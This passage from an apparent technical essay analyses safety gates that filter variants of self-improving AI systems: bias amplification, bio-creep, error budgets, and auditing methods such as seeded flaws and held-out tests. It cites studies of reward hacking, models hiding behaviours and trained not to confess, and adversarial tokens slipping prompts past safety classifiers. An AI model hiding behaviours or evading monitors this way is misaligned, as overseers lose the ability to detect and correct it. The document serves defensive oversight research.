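Developers can also mix real data into each round's training set. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average weight then stays above its level in the real data. They also prove that the model stays within a fixed distance of the real data if the real share exceeds (*K* − 1)/*K*, or 75% when curators choose among four candidates. A smaller share may be enough in practice. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, the curator favored images that a classifier could label confidently. Some classes crowded out others when the generator trained only on its own images, but the classes stayed roughly balanced when two-thirds of the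 data were real.

In the example with the hidden flaw, suppose half of each round's training data come from the original mix of answers. The model then settles at 32% obviously harmful answers, 35% safe ones and 33% with the hidden flaw. Answers with the hidden flaw no longer take over, but the original mix keeps reintroducing obviously harmful ones.

Fresh data work better if people have checked, without using the gate, that every answer is safe. The flaw then dies out if these checked answers make up more than half of the training data. If they make up 40%, the flaw settles in a fifth of the model's answers. The share must be this high because the gate gives flawed answers twice the weight of safe ones. If the gate weighted them equally, any constant share of checked answers would eventually remove the flaw. A 10% share, for example, would shrink the flaw's share by 10% per round once obvious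 harm was gone.

Adding real data also makes the model's final value depend on how strict the gate is. In the one-number example, the model settles at 1 under both gates without real data. If half the data are real and have a mean of 0, it settles at 0.42 under the stricter gate and 0.21 under the looser one, because the stricter gate pulls harder toward 1.

All this assumes the real data are independent of the gate. If the gate has also filtered them, they carry its bias back into the model. Real data also don't fully protect against adversarial curation. In Wei and Zhang's experiments, real data moved the model toward the real mix of classes, but not toward the mix users preferred.

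### How much of this holds for language models

The theorems cover models that reproduce their training data exactly or that fit a linear regression. Language models do neither, and they can generalize from approved answers to new ones. The claim that language models will converge to a gate's preferences is therefore an inference supported by a few experiments.

In the closest test, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) retrained Qwen-2.5, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, for 30 rounds (*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*). In each round, the model generated 500 answers and was trained on those selected using a scoring model. Selecting only by scores from Llama Guard, a safety classifier, made the answers safer but less helpful. Selecting only for helpfulness had the opposite effect. The final share of distinct word pairs, a measure of variety, was 0.47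 to 0.49 with a single score and about 0.60 when each selection used one of the two scores at random.

Falahati and colleagues prove, for idealized models, that alternating between two sufficiently different scores preserves a mixture of outputs. In their image experiments, outputs stayed varied in a given quality mainly when one of the scores measured that quality. So adding a second gate with the same blind spot as the first would presumably not help.

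Yi and colleagues retrained a smaller language model on its own news summaries for 15 rounds, keeping the best 12.5% each time. Its summaries improved and then leveled off, as the theory predicts. But the verifier compared them with human-written reference summaries, so the experiment doesn't show what a biased gate would do.

There is also some evidence that the loop mainly makes existing outputs more common. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026), a language model trained on its own programs after an exact interpreter had checked them. Training helped, but when both models were allowed many attempts, the original model overtook the trained one in every training run.

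False accepts in the training data can affect a model's behavior long after filtering. *Countdown-Code* (2026) studies reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task. When the researchers removed every hacking example from an already filtered training set, hacking stayed near zero throughout later reinforcement learning.

### How a gate's bias becomes a property of the models

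If the inference holds and a gate's error stays the same, each round trains the next model to produce more of what the gate wrongly favors, and the finished model will do so even where no gate is in use.

The change may not show up in the gate's own figures. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) describes a loop in which a cheap model answered math problems and a stronger one checked the answers without seeing the solutions. The checker's estimate of the error rate stayed near 3%, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. This single training run shows that a checker can miss a large decline, but not that training on approved answers causes one, because the cheap model trained on corrections of rejected answers.

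To compare the two kinds of training, Rajput and colleagues used a simulated classification task in which the checker approved everything in one region. The final error rate was 25% when the model trained on corrections alone, 30% when it also trained on approved outputs, and 33% without training. Approved outputs made training less effective, but they didn't push the error above the untrained rate, as the researchers had thought possible. What the model learned elsewhere also corrected some of its errors in the region where the checker approved everything.

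A fixed gate may also miss a larger share of errors as the generator improves. Rajput and colleagues found that the same checker approved 12% of the wrong answers from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from a model with 14 billion, which made fewer but more convincing mistakes.

Loss of variety makes some of a gate's errors harder to find. Suppose every answer is safe, but the gate gives half the usual weight to the 10% that admit uncertainty. An auditor who samples 200 answers from the first model will find about 20 that admit uncertainty. After five rounds of training, the gate still makes the same mistake, but such answers make up only 0.35% of the total, so a sample of 200 will contain fewer than one on average.

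Some traits may pass from one model to another without being visible in any single output. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), a model instructed to love a particular animal paraphrased unrelated text. Training on the paraphrases raised another model's preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points, even when the text expressed dislike of it. A gate that checks each output for harmful content would find nothing to reject. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes this kind of transfer to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. If so, the risk depends on both what the gate approves and how developers train the next model.

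## Limit the errors that add up over many approvals

The small losses a gate permits can add up to a large one. Suppose a gate accepts any variant whose safety score is no more than 0.5 points below that of the last approved version. The score can fall 20 points over forty approvals, even if every decision follows the rule correctly. Researchers who study drug trials call this bio-creep. It arises in noninferiority trials, which aim to show that a new drug isn't worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. If each new drug becomes the standard for the next trial, the drugs can get steadily worse.

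A smaller margin slows the decline but requires more tasks per test. Suppose two versions are equally safe but give different results on 10% of tasks. To have an 80% chance of showing that the newer one is at most 0.5 points worse, a paired test at the usual 5% error level needs about 25,000 tasks. With a margin of 5 points, it needs about 250. Detecting a 20-point loss since the original version takes only about 40 tasks, even if the two versions give different results on 30% of them. Keeping the original version and comparing each candidate with it too therefore adds little testing.

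### Which version to compare with

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied bio-creep in diagnostic software that its maker keeps updating. The US Food and Drug Administration had proposed that year that makers could deploy updates without a new review each time if they followed a protocol the agency had approved in advance. The proposal didn't specify how such a protocol should test updates.

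Feng and colleagues score each version by the share of sick patients it detects and the share of healthy patients it clears. They call an update acceptable if it improves at least one measure and worsens neither by more than 5 points. This rule also permits bio-creep. In one simulation, each proposal is 2.5 points worse than the approved version on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that worsens alternates. Every proposal is acceptable, but two approvals in a row lower both measures by 1.25 points.

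The table gives the share of sick patients detected in three of their simulations.

| Policy | Proposals slowly worsen (final version) | Proposals rise and fall (final version) | Proposals improve quickly (average over the run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
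| Compare with every approved version, within an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |

Comparing proposals only with the last approved version let both measures fall by about 7 points in the first simulation. Comparing them only with the original prevented this, but did badly when proposals first improved and then alternated between getting worse and better. Even the poor proposals were better than the weak original, so this policy approved about 43 versions in 100 time points and lost much of the earlier improvement.

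The last policy avoids both problems by requiring an update to be acceptable relative to every version approved so far. If all the tests are right, no measure can fall more than 5 points below its highest level in any approved version. The policy compares a proposal with the oldest approved version first, then with each later one, and stops at the first failure. This order lets it run every comparison at the full error level without raising the overall chance of a mistake. But it is slower than approving everything, averaging 75.3% compared with 79.0% when every proposal was 4 points better than the approved version.

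The policy's error budget limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of about 15 time points. Each new proposal uses part of the budget, which the policy gets back once the proposal's tests have left the window. Otherwise, the budget would run out and approvals would stop. But restoring the budget also lets errors add up, so the limit allows about six bad approvals over 500 rounds. Feng and colleagues conclude that an automatic policy can't control errors indefinitely without giving up a lot of improvement, and they suggest a full review by human experts every couple of years.

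They also tried a policy that earns extra budget whenever a version proves better than the previous benchmark. The policy rewards new benchmarks rather than approvals because a maker could inflate the number of approvals by alternating between two versions that are each acceptable relative to the other.

The guarantee holds however the maker chooses proposals, even if the maker learns from every past decision, because each test uses data collected after the proposal. For a safety gate, selection and adaptation can therefore make bad candidates more common without raising the chance that a given bad candidate passes. But a flaw that never appears in the monitoring data can pass every comparison, whether the candidate is compared with the original version or the latest one.

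### When conditions of use change

The guarantee assumes that patients stay the same over time. If they change, a version that was better may become worse. In a simulation where the relative merits of versions kept changing, the error-budget policy ended up detecting 63.3% of sick patients, compared with 77.3% for keeping the first version.

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) proposes a policy that learns how readily to approve updates. It runs several approval strategies side by side, from approving every update to using no model at all, and gives more weight to those with lower losses so far. The software can also decline to make a prediction, for a fixed penalty, and refer the patient to a doctor.

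Feng proves that the average loss can't exceed the loss from declining by more than a chosen margin. The proof allows conditions to change in response to the software, for example when doctors come to trust it, but only by a limited amount in each period. It also requires correct labels for a random sample of patients in every period. In the simulations, the margin is 60% of the loss from declining, which is a loose limit. Because the limit applies to an average, it offers little protection against a single catastrophic failure.

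Feng also tested the policy on ten years of records from more than 40,000 intensive-care patients. Without updates, a model's loss in predicting deaths rose from 0.08 to 0.10. The learned policy kept the average loss at about 0.08. Approving every update did slightly better, at 0.075, but would have been risky without knowing in advance that the updates were good. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, the average error of a model without updates rose from 0.85 to 1.15 stars. Because an old version can become a poor standard, an operator who compares new variants with the original should run both under current conditions rather than rely on the original's old score.

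### Error budgets for self-improving agents

Researchers have recently built similar gates for AI agents that rewrite their own prompts and tools. *SGM* (2025) limits the chance that the gate accepts even one change that isn't an improvement during a whole run. It notes that a gate could meet this limit by rejecting everything. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) tested two versions of the SGM gate and found that they nearly did this, accepting three updates in 60 runs of 30 rounds each.

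Gao and colleagues limit the expected share of accepted updates that are unacceptably worse. Their gate collects evidence task by task and accepts an update once the evidence reaches a threshold. They set the limit at 30% and spread it evenly over 30 rounds, which makes the first threshold 100, so an unacceptable update has at most a 1 in 100 chance of reaching it. If the gate accepts the first update, the next threshold falls to 50, because more accepted updates can contain more errors without raising the share.

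An ordinary gate accepted any update with a higher score. Across six combinations of benchmark and model, 46% of the updates it accepted brought no improvement, compared with 3% for the new gate. The final gain was also slightly larger with the new gate (24.8 points against 23.6).

However, the method still allows bio-creep. It compares each update only with the latest version, and it counts an update as unacceptable only if it loses at least 10 points. Five accepted updates could each lose 9 points, 45 in total, without any of them counting as an error. This didn't happen in the experiments, where the largest average fall from a peak was 0.27 points, but the agent in those experiments was trying to improve the same score that the gate measured. If an agent were trying to improve its coding and the gate measured safety, nothing would push the safety score back up.

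*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that ensures, with a chosen probability such as 95%, that every change it accepts in a run is a true improvement. The gate reports only whether it accepted a change, and it divides the allowed chance of error among all the sequences of decisions that could have led to the current candidate. With one candidate per round and a 5% chance of error overall, the first candidate is allotted 1.25%, while a candidate in round 100, after five acceptances, is allotted about 2 in a quadrillion. The improvement needed for reliable detection grows only by a factor of 2.6, from 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points if two versions differ on 10% of 10,000 tasks.

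They tested the gate on a program that classifies forest land. None of the roughly 270 changes it accepted turned out to be false improvements, compared with 20.7% of those accepted by one competing method. The program's final accuracy was about as good as with the best competing method. The gate also keeps a running lower bound on the total gain over the original version, which an auditor could use to check for bio-creep directly.

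Requiring every update to be a proven improvement works better for capability than for safety. Most useful updates leave safety about the same, so a gate that required proof of greater safety would reject nearly all of them. An operator could instead require proof that an update improves capability and is at most a small margin less safe than the safest version approved so far.

### How many improvements a risk budget allows

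Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, studies how much a system can improve if its gate must almost never accept an unsafe variant. Let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts an unsafe variant in round *n*, and *a*ₙ the chance that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens requires two things of a gate that runs forever:

- δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … must have a finite total, so that there is some chance of never accepting an unsafe variant.
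- *a*₁ + *a*₂ + *a*₃ + … must grow without limit, so that the system never stops improving.

A gate with a constant false accept rate fails the first condition. If that rate is 1%, the gate has only a 0.7% chance of rejecting 500 unsafe variants in a row. A gate that rejects everything fails the second condition.

The two rates are linked because safe and unsafe variants overlap. To accept very few unsafe variants, the gate has to accept only scores that are far more common among safe ones, and few safe variants score that well. Scrivens expresses this as

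*a* ≤ *C* × δ^β,

where β is less than 1 and both constants depend on the overlap. For example, suppose the scores of safe and unsafe variants follow bell curves of equal width whose centers are one standard deviation apart. Scrivens calls this a separation of 1. The limit is then 2.72 × δ^(2/3), so a gate that accepts 1% of unsafe variants can accept at most 12.6% of safe ones. Making δ a thousand times smaller makes the limit a hundred times smaller.

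The main theorem applies this to gates whose false accept rate falls at least as fast as *c*/*n*^*p*, with *p* greater than 1. With *p* = 2 and β = 2/3, the upper bound on *a*ₙ shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*^(4/3), so these bounds have a finite sum. A gate on this schedule meets the first condition but fails the second, because it eventually accepts almost nothing.

Scrivens calculates the best possible result exactly for a run of fixed length. The best strategy is to spread the risk budget evenly, so a budget of 1 over 100 rounds allows a false accept rate of 1% per round. With bell-curve scores, the threshold must then be 2.33 standard deviations above the unsafe average. If the safe average is 1 standard deviation above the unsafe one, the threshold is 1.33 above the safe average, and 9.2% of safe variants pass. Over 100 rounds, these acceptance rates add up to 9.2. With the same budget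 over a million rounds, the threshold rises to 4.75 above the unsafe average and 3.75 above the safe one. Only 0.0087% of safe variants pass in each round, but the rates add up to 87.

The same calculation for other separations, still with a budget of 1, gives very different totals.

| Separation | Safe variants accepted in 100 rounds | In a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 9.2 | 87 |
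| 2.38 | 52 | 8,800 |
| 4.75 | 99 | 500,000 |

If its scores follow bell curves, the gate in the two-by-two table, which accepts 95% of safe variants and catches 77% of unsafe ones, has a separation of 2.38. To accept half of all safe variants, a gate needs a separation of 2.33 for 100 rounds and 4.75 for a million. Separation grows with the square root of the number of independent, equally good tests, so going from 100 rounds to a million would take about four times as many tests. Combining classifiers can't avoid the theorem, as Scrivens argues, because the combination is itself a classifier, but a combination with more information can have a much higher limit.

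The totals of 9 and 87 also depend on an unusual way of counting, which puts a safe candidate in every round to compute the totals but an unsafe one in every round to set the risk budget. Suppose instead that 10% of candidates are unsafe and the operator will tolerate one expected false accept in total. Over 100 rounds, δ can then be 10%. With a separation of 1, the gate accepts 39% of the 90 safe candidates, or 35. Over a million rounds it accepts about 490. These totals are several times larger than 9 and 87, but still small compared with the number of candidates.

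### Whether the theorem covers a changing population

The main theorem leaves out schedules that fall more slowly than *c*/*n*^*p* but still have a finite total, such as δₙ proportional to 1/(*n* (ln *n*)²). Scrivens acknowledges that the best classifier may meet both conditions on such a schedule. With bell-curve scores it meets both for any separation above zero, because *a*ₙ falls slowly enough for its sum to grow without limit. An operator could choose such a schedule, but it would make little difference in practice, because the totals in the table are the most that any schedule can achieve in that number of rounds.

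A more serious gap is that the theorem assumes the same populations of safe and unsafe variants in every round, which leaves out the gate's own effect on them. An appendix extends the theorem to changing populations and claims that the result holds for every schedule with a finite total. The proof doesn't establish this, because it doesn't show that the sum of δₙ^β stays finite for general schedules. It shows only that the sum over *N* rounds is at most *N*^(1−β) × *B*^β, where *B* is the risk budget, and this bound keeps growing with *N*. With β = 2/3 and *B* = 1, it is 4.6 for 100 rounds and 100 for a million.

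The claim is false as stated. The slow schedule with bell-curve scores is a counterexample, because a population that never changes is a special case of one that may change.

For schedules of the form *c*/*n*^*p*, the extension works once a mistake in the algebra is corrected. The exponent β equals 1 − 1/α, where α can be chosen within limits in the proof. The sum is finite if *p*β is above 1, so *p* must exceed α/(α − 1), not α as written in the appendix. If α is 1.5, for instance, *p* must exceed 3 rather than 1.5. With bell curves of equal width, the corrected theorem holds as long as the separation stays within some fixed limit.

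Scrivens also presents the fixed-length calculation as not requiring a constant population, but the formula uses a single separation for the whole run. If the separation varies, the result is a true upper limit only when the operator enters the highest separation reached during the run.

When the gate has a blind spot, a simpler result does cover changing populations and every schedule. Suppose at least 20% of unsafe variants in each round are in the blind spot and pass as often as safe ones. Then δ is at least 0.2 × *a* in each round, so if the δs add up to at most 1, the *a*s add up to at most 5, however long the run.

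This limit gets tighter as a gate goes blind. Once nearly all the remaining unsafe variants are in the blind spot, δ is nearly equal to *a*, and the limit falls from 5 to about 1. Such variants may be rare by then, so the actual number of false accepts can be much lower than the sum of the δs. In the three-type example, the final mix has 15 safe variants for every unsafe one, so an operator who could tolerate only one false accept would have to stop after about 16 approvals.

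### The classifier experiments

In the companion experiments, Scrivens tested 18 classifiers as gates for the simulated robot that steers around obstacles, and all failed the two conditions. One classifier that never changed accepted an average of 37% of unsafe variants and 42% of safe ones over 500 rounds. Another, retrained every 50 rounds, rejected everything after round 42. A deep network classified its training examples perfectly but did little better than chance on new ones. Its acceptance rates added up to 52 for unsafe variants and 66 for safe ones.

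Scrivens then tested five kinds of classifier on three standard control benchmarks, which simulate a robot arm, a swimmer and a runner. All five failed again. On the runner, every classifier had a higher total for unsafe variants than for safe ones.

These results are weak evidence about gates in general because the classifiers used only the controllers' parameters, or summary statistics of them, not their behavior, and because the measured separation on the three benchmarks was only 0.06 to 0.09. At a separation of 0.09, even the best possible gate that accepts 1% of unsafe variants accepts only 1.3% of safe ones. A gate that ran each controller on five short simulated trips did better. Its acceptance rates added up to 17 for unsafe variants and 49 for safe ones.

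Any gate with a constant false accept rate fails the first condition by definition. In a test on artificial data with a separation of 2, the best classifier caught 81.5% of unsafe variants and accepted 86.4% of safe ones, but still counted as a failure. No gate tightened fast enough to keep the total risk finite while continuing to accept variants, so the experiments mostly show that ordinary classifiers have steady error rates.

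### Accepting only changes inside a verified region

Scrivens's alternative is to accept a variant only if its parameters are close enough to those of a version already shown to be safe. Suppose a controller keeps the robot at least a distance *m* from every obstacle on a set of test routes, and changing its parameters by one unit can shift the robot's path by at most *L*. Then any controller whose parameters are within *m*/*L* of the original's also avoids the obstacles on those routes. If *m* and *L* are correct, the gate never falsely accepts a variant on the routes it covers.

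In the main example, *m* was 0.326 and *L* was 44.57, so the region had a radius of 0.0073. The gate accepted all 500 proposed changes, and none was unsafe. Each check took 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 milliseconds for running the oracle.

These changes were about 30 times smaller than the ones the classifiers had to judge, and the region would accept fewer than one in a million changes of that larger size. The 500 changes must also have been separate variations on the same controller. A typical change moved the parameters by 0.005, so 500 random changes in succession would usually have ended about 0.11 from the start, far outside the region. The proof that this gate allows unlimited accepted variants also counts separate variations, and accepting unlimited variants within a small region doesn't amount to unlimited improvement. When Scrivens searched the region for better controllers,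 performance rose by 3% before the search had used 95% of the radius.

To improve further, the system has to move to a new version, verify it with the oracle and draw a new region around it. On the obstacle task, ten such regions raised performance by 10.4%. But the search for better performance also pushed the robot closer to obstacles, reducing its distance to the nearest one from 0.357 to 0.050. This resembles bio-creep, except that the decline stops at the boundary of what counts as safe. The operator could stop it earlier by requiring every new version to keep, say, half of the original distance.

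On the robot arm benchmark, by contrast, the safety margin grew as performance improved. But Scrivens had defined a safe controller there as one with a high enough average reward, so the two were bound to rise together. When Scrivens added obstacles to the arm's workspace, the margin fell from 0.046 to 0.001 and progress nearly stopped. In one of five runs, the gate also made six false accepts in 400 checks, which couldn't have happened if *m* and *L* had been right. Scrivens had estimated *L* on this benchmark as 2.5 times the largest effect seen in a sample of changes. Scrivens also derived limits by calculation for the obstacle task, but for the largest controller they gave a region more than 700 times smaller than the estimated one.

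The method is harder to apply to language models. Scrivens tested it on GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model, and counted a variant as safe if its perplexity stayed below twice the starting value. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, but a model could learn to follow harmful requests and still predict ordinary text well. All 50 variants sampled inside the region passed, but so did 92 of the 100 sampled outside it.

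A later test, on a Qwen model with 7.6 billion parameters, used ten adversarial prompts as its safety check. The gate accepted 158 of 200 fine-tuning steps without running the prompts, because those steps stayed inside a verified region. The other 42 steps were checked with the prompts and passed, so the reported absence of violations is based on those 42 checks. When Scrivens repeated the test with 50 prompts, 20 of the 49 checks failed, and the final model failed too.

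The calculation of the region is also doubtful here. The safety margin appears to be the share of prompts that the model handles safely, which with ten prompts can change only in jumps of 10 percentage points. If a tiny change in the weights can determine whether the model handles one prompt safely, no finite *L* limits the effect on the margin. Scrivens gives a formula for how much fine-tuning can change a model's output, but for a model of this size it allows only about two training steps before the next verification, and each verification needs an oracle, which language models don't have.

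## Test whether the gate still catches what it should

The pass rate is the only figure an operator always has, but it depends on three unknown quantities. If the pass rate of the gate in the two-by-two table rises from 87.8% to 92%, a change in any one of those quantities could explain the whole rise.

| Possible change | Size of the change | Unsafe share of accepted variants afterward |
|---|---|---|
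| Fewer candidates are unsafe | From 10% to 4.2% | 1.0% |
| The gate accepts more of the safe variants | From 95% to 99.7% | 2.5% |
| The gate catches fewer of the unsafe variants | From 77% to 35% | 7.1% |

Before the rise, 2.6% of accepted variants were unsafe. Safer candidates would cut that share by more than half, while a weaker gate would nearly triple it.

To tell these apart, the operator needs evidence from outside the gate's routine verdicts. The four main ways to get it are to submit variants known to be unsafe, audit a random share of accepted variants, run a second test that isn't used for selection, and re-run old failures whenever the gate changes.

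### Seeding known unsafe variants

The operator can mix unsafe variants, or seeds, into the ordinary candidates and count how many the gate rejects. One way to make a seed is to fine-tune a safe model until it shows a chosen flaw, then confirm the flaw by hand. Reviewers shouldn't know which candidates are seeds, and the operator has to remove any seed that passes the gate before it can become a parent.

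If the gate misses none of *n* seeds, its miss rate on variants of that kind is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same rule to surgeons who have seen no complications in more than 30 patients. With 60 seeds the limit is 5%, because a gate that missed 5% of such variants would have only a 4.6% chance of catching all 60. If the gate misses one seed, the operator needs 93 seeds in total to support the same limit. A limit of 1% takes 299 seeds with no misses, or 473 with one.

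These figures assume that the seeds are independent. If the 60 seeds are ten near-copies of each of six flawed models, the gate may catch or miss all ten copies of a model together. The evidence is then closer to six successes in six trials, which only puts the miss rate below 39%.

They also apply only to the kinds of flaw the operator seeded and the way the operator produced them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 language models with hidden behaviors, such as secret political loyalties, that the models don't admit to when asked. Auditors had more success with models that had learned the behavior from synthetic documents than with those that had learned it from demonstrations. Training the models further not to confess made them even harder to audit. An operator who seeds only flaws that are easy to detect will overestimate how much the gate catches. Covering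 many kinds of flaw also leaves fewer seeds for each. AuditBench has 14 behaviors, with an average of four models for each, and catching all four shows only that the miss rate for that behavior is below 53%.

Seeds are easiest to label if "unsafe" describes an event, such as using another person's password. If it describes an intention, such as deceiving the user on purpose, people who try to get seeds past the gate will tend to produce ambiguous cases, and nobody can be sure the gate was wrong to accept them.

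Seeding also can't reveal that a gate has gone blind because its candidates have changed. In the three-type example, the gate never changes, so it would catch about 82% of seeds made in the original proportions in every round, even as its catch rate among real candidates fell to 6%. A drop in the seeded catch rate is good evidence that the gate has become weaker, but you can't infer much from a steady rate about what the gate now catches.

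### Auditing a random share of accepted variants

A random audit examines the real survivors, so it can find flaws that nobody thought to seed. It takes more work per variant because each needs a thorough investigation, and most will turn out to be safe.

If a share *s* of accepted variants has a flaw that the audit always recognizes, the number of audits needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one is

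*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *s*).

A 95% chance of finding at least one blind-spot variant takes 49 audits if the variant is present at 6%, roughly its level in the three-type example, and 598 if it is present at 0.5%. Fewer audits are enough when they cover much of a small population. If five of 1,000 accepted variants have the flaw, auditing about 450 of them gives the same 95% chance of finding one. A developer who has released only ten models should audit all ten, but can't conclude much about the next release. At 95% confidence, ten clean results are consistent with a process that produces unsafe models up to 26% of the time.

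Audits can also show why the pass rate rose to 92%. In 100 random audits, the operator would expect to find one unsafe variant if the candidates have become safer and seven if the gate has become weaker. If the operator treats four or more as a sign of a weaker gate, that judgment will be wrong about 2% of the time in the first case and 7% in the second.

*Error Rates in Cervical Cytological Screening Tests* gives a method for turning such a sample into a miss rate, and it works equally well for a gate. Suppose the operator audits 100 of the 878 accepted variants in the two-by-two table and finds three unsafe, which scales up to about 26 among all 878. If investigation shows that 77 of the 122 rejected variants were unsafe, the estimated catch rate is 77 ÷ (77 + 26), or 75%, close to the true 77%. Treating all 122 rejections as correct would raise the estimate to 82%.

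But three is a small number to scale up. The 95% confidence interval for the unsafe share is 0.6% to 8.5%, so the catch rate could be from 51% to 93%. If the operator audits some kinds of variant more often than others, the findings also need weighting to account for each kind's chance of an audit.

### When the audit misses flaws too

Laboratories that screen for cervical cancer have long re-read some of the smears they first called negative. *The human false‐negative rate of rescreening Pap tests* (Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur, 2001) measured how well this works, using a trial with 25,124 slides. When uncertain abnormalities were counted as well as definite ones, routine re-reading missed 73% of the abnormal slides, more than three times the miss rate of the first reading. One likely reason is that the first reader had already picked out the easy cases. An automated instrument missed only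 34% on the second look, which suggests that an audit should use a different method from the gate.

An audit that finds only some of the flaws has to be much larger. The table gives the number of audits needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one flawed variant.

| Share of flaws the audit recognizes | Flaw present at 6% | Flaw present at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| All | 49 | 598 |
| Half | 99 | 1,197 |
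| 27%, as in routine re-reading | 184 | 2,218 |

If an audit recognizes only 27% of the variants that have a flaw, and it finds none among 598 variants, the flaw could still affect up to about 1.9% of them. An operator who assumes the audit catches every case might put that limit at 0.5%.

An operator can estimate how much an audit misses by planting known flaws among the items it checks, as well as among those the gate checks. According to *Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh cervical screening program, at least two laboratories mixed known positive slides into those awaiting a second look. The planted flaws have to resemble the ones that get past the gate, or the audit will look better than it is.

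An operator can also choose between a few careful audits and many quick ones. *Detection of false negative Pap smears by rapid reviewing* (Arbyn and Schenck) pooled 14 studies of brief second looks. Quickly reviewing every negative smear found 4.7 times as many missed abnormal smears as fully re-reading a random 10%. Per smear, the full reading still found about twice as many (10 ÷ 4.7). Quick reviews also create follow-up work, since only about one in 11 of the smears they flagged was truly abnormal. For a gate, quick checks of every accepted variant are probably better for removing flaws, while careful random audits are better for estimating how many there are, and an operator with enough staff could do both.

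### Keeping a second test out of selection

In Turku, a second chlamydia test exposed a variant that the laboratory's usual test had missed. A gate's operator can likewise run a second test on the variants the gate accepts and track how often it flags one. Nobody should use the second test's results to choose variants, tune models or adjust the gate.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) measured how much a second classifier can add, using classifiers that judge prompts rather than model variants. An attack program added 20 tokens (short pieces of text) to each of 100 prompts, chosen to make one classifier, DeBERTa, rate the prompt as safe. This produced 49 prompts that DeBERTa passed. Llama Guard, which the program had not targeted, disagreed with DeBERTa strongly enough to raise an alarm on 37 of the 49. With random tokens instead,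 the disagreement raised an alarm on only six.

A classifier with the same architecture as DeBERTa did even better, flagging 46 of the 49. So a second test may not need a very different design to help, though four classifiers are too few to be sure.

The advantage shrank when the program targeted both classifiers at once. In a separate experiment, two versions of a larger DeBERTa model both initially rated 13 prompts as unsafe, and the program got six of them past both versions. Repeatedly selecting variants by their results on a reserved test could weaken the test in a similar way, even if nobody attacks it deliberately.

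When the reserved test detects a dangerous variant, the operator can hardly release it, but rejecting it makes the test part of the gate. One solution is to stop the loop, repair the gate and replace the reserved test with a new one. This requires a steady supply of new tests, as well as the resources to run them.

Small changes in how often the reserved test disagrees with the gate are also hard to detect. If the test usually flags 2% of accepted variants, the operator needs about 370 accepted variants in each period for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 6%. The test may also share the gate's blind spot, in which case both will accept the same unsafe variants.

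### Re-running old failures after retraining

Retraining can make a gate forget a flaw that it used to catch. To check for this, the operator can save every confirmed failure and run the whole collection through each new version of the gate before using it. This takes little more than storage and computing time, as long as the old variants still run. The test needs the same sample sizes as seeds do, so ten saved examples of one kind of failure are too few to show that the gate misses less than 26% of that kind.

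The collection becomes a much weaker test if the operator also trains the gate on it, because the gate may learn to catch the saved variants but miss new ones with the same flaw. The operator can train on half the collection and test on the rest, keeping variants with a common ancestor in the same half. Adding newly made examples of old flaws also helps.

Known safe variants should go through the gate at the same time. One of Scrivens's retrained classifiers rejected everything after round 42, so it would have passed any test that contained only unsafe variants.

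Testing the gate on old failures can't reveal a flaw that nobody has found yet. These tests are best at detecting sudden losses in what the gate catches, such as those that can occur when one-sided labels make it alternate between learning and forgetting.

### Measures that hold up under feedback

Even good audits can mislead an operator who looks only at the overall result. Suppose half the variants a gate accepts have low risk scores and half have medium ones, and audits find that 1% of the low-scoring variants and 10% of the medium-scoring ones are unsafe. Overall, 5.5% of accepted variants are unsafe. A year later, 90% of accepted variants have low scores, but 5% of those are now unsafe, while the rate for medium scores is still 10%. The overall rate is still 5.5%, although low-scoring variants are now five times as likely to be unsafe.

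*Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in hospital software that predicts which patients will become seriously ill. Doctors treat many of the patients it flags, and treatment can prevent the illness, so only untreated patients show whether a prediction was right. Who goes untreated depends on how much the doctors trust the software. In one simulation, doctors began to rely more on a classifier that hadn't changed, and a monitor that tracked the overall misclassification rate then raised far more false alarms than it was designed to.

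The remedy is to compare patients who received the same prediction. For a risk score, the hospital can check calibration, meaning whether about 20% of untreated patients with a predicted risk of 20% become ill. For a yes-or-no classifier, it can track predictive values, such as the share of patients rated low-risk who stay well. Feng and colleagues prove that the untreated patients are enough to detect a change in these measures if either of two conditions holds:

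- Among patients with the same predicted risk, and the same values of any other factors the monitor takes into account, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would happen without treatment.
- Untreated patients may differ from all patients with the same predicted risk, but the difference stays constant over time.

A gate that accepts or rejects by score alone meets the first condition, since two variants with the same score get the same verdict. But it provides no outcomes for the scores it rejects. A similar problem arose in the simulations when doctors trusted the software enough to treat nearly every high-risk patient. A method that gave extra weight to untreated patients who had been likely to get treatment then had no power to detect a problem. The method Feng and colleagues propose did better, but it usually took longer to detect a problem when trust was high and the predictions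 had worsened most for high-risk patients.

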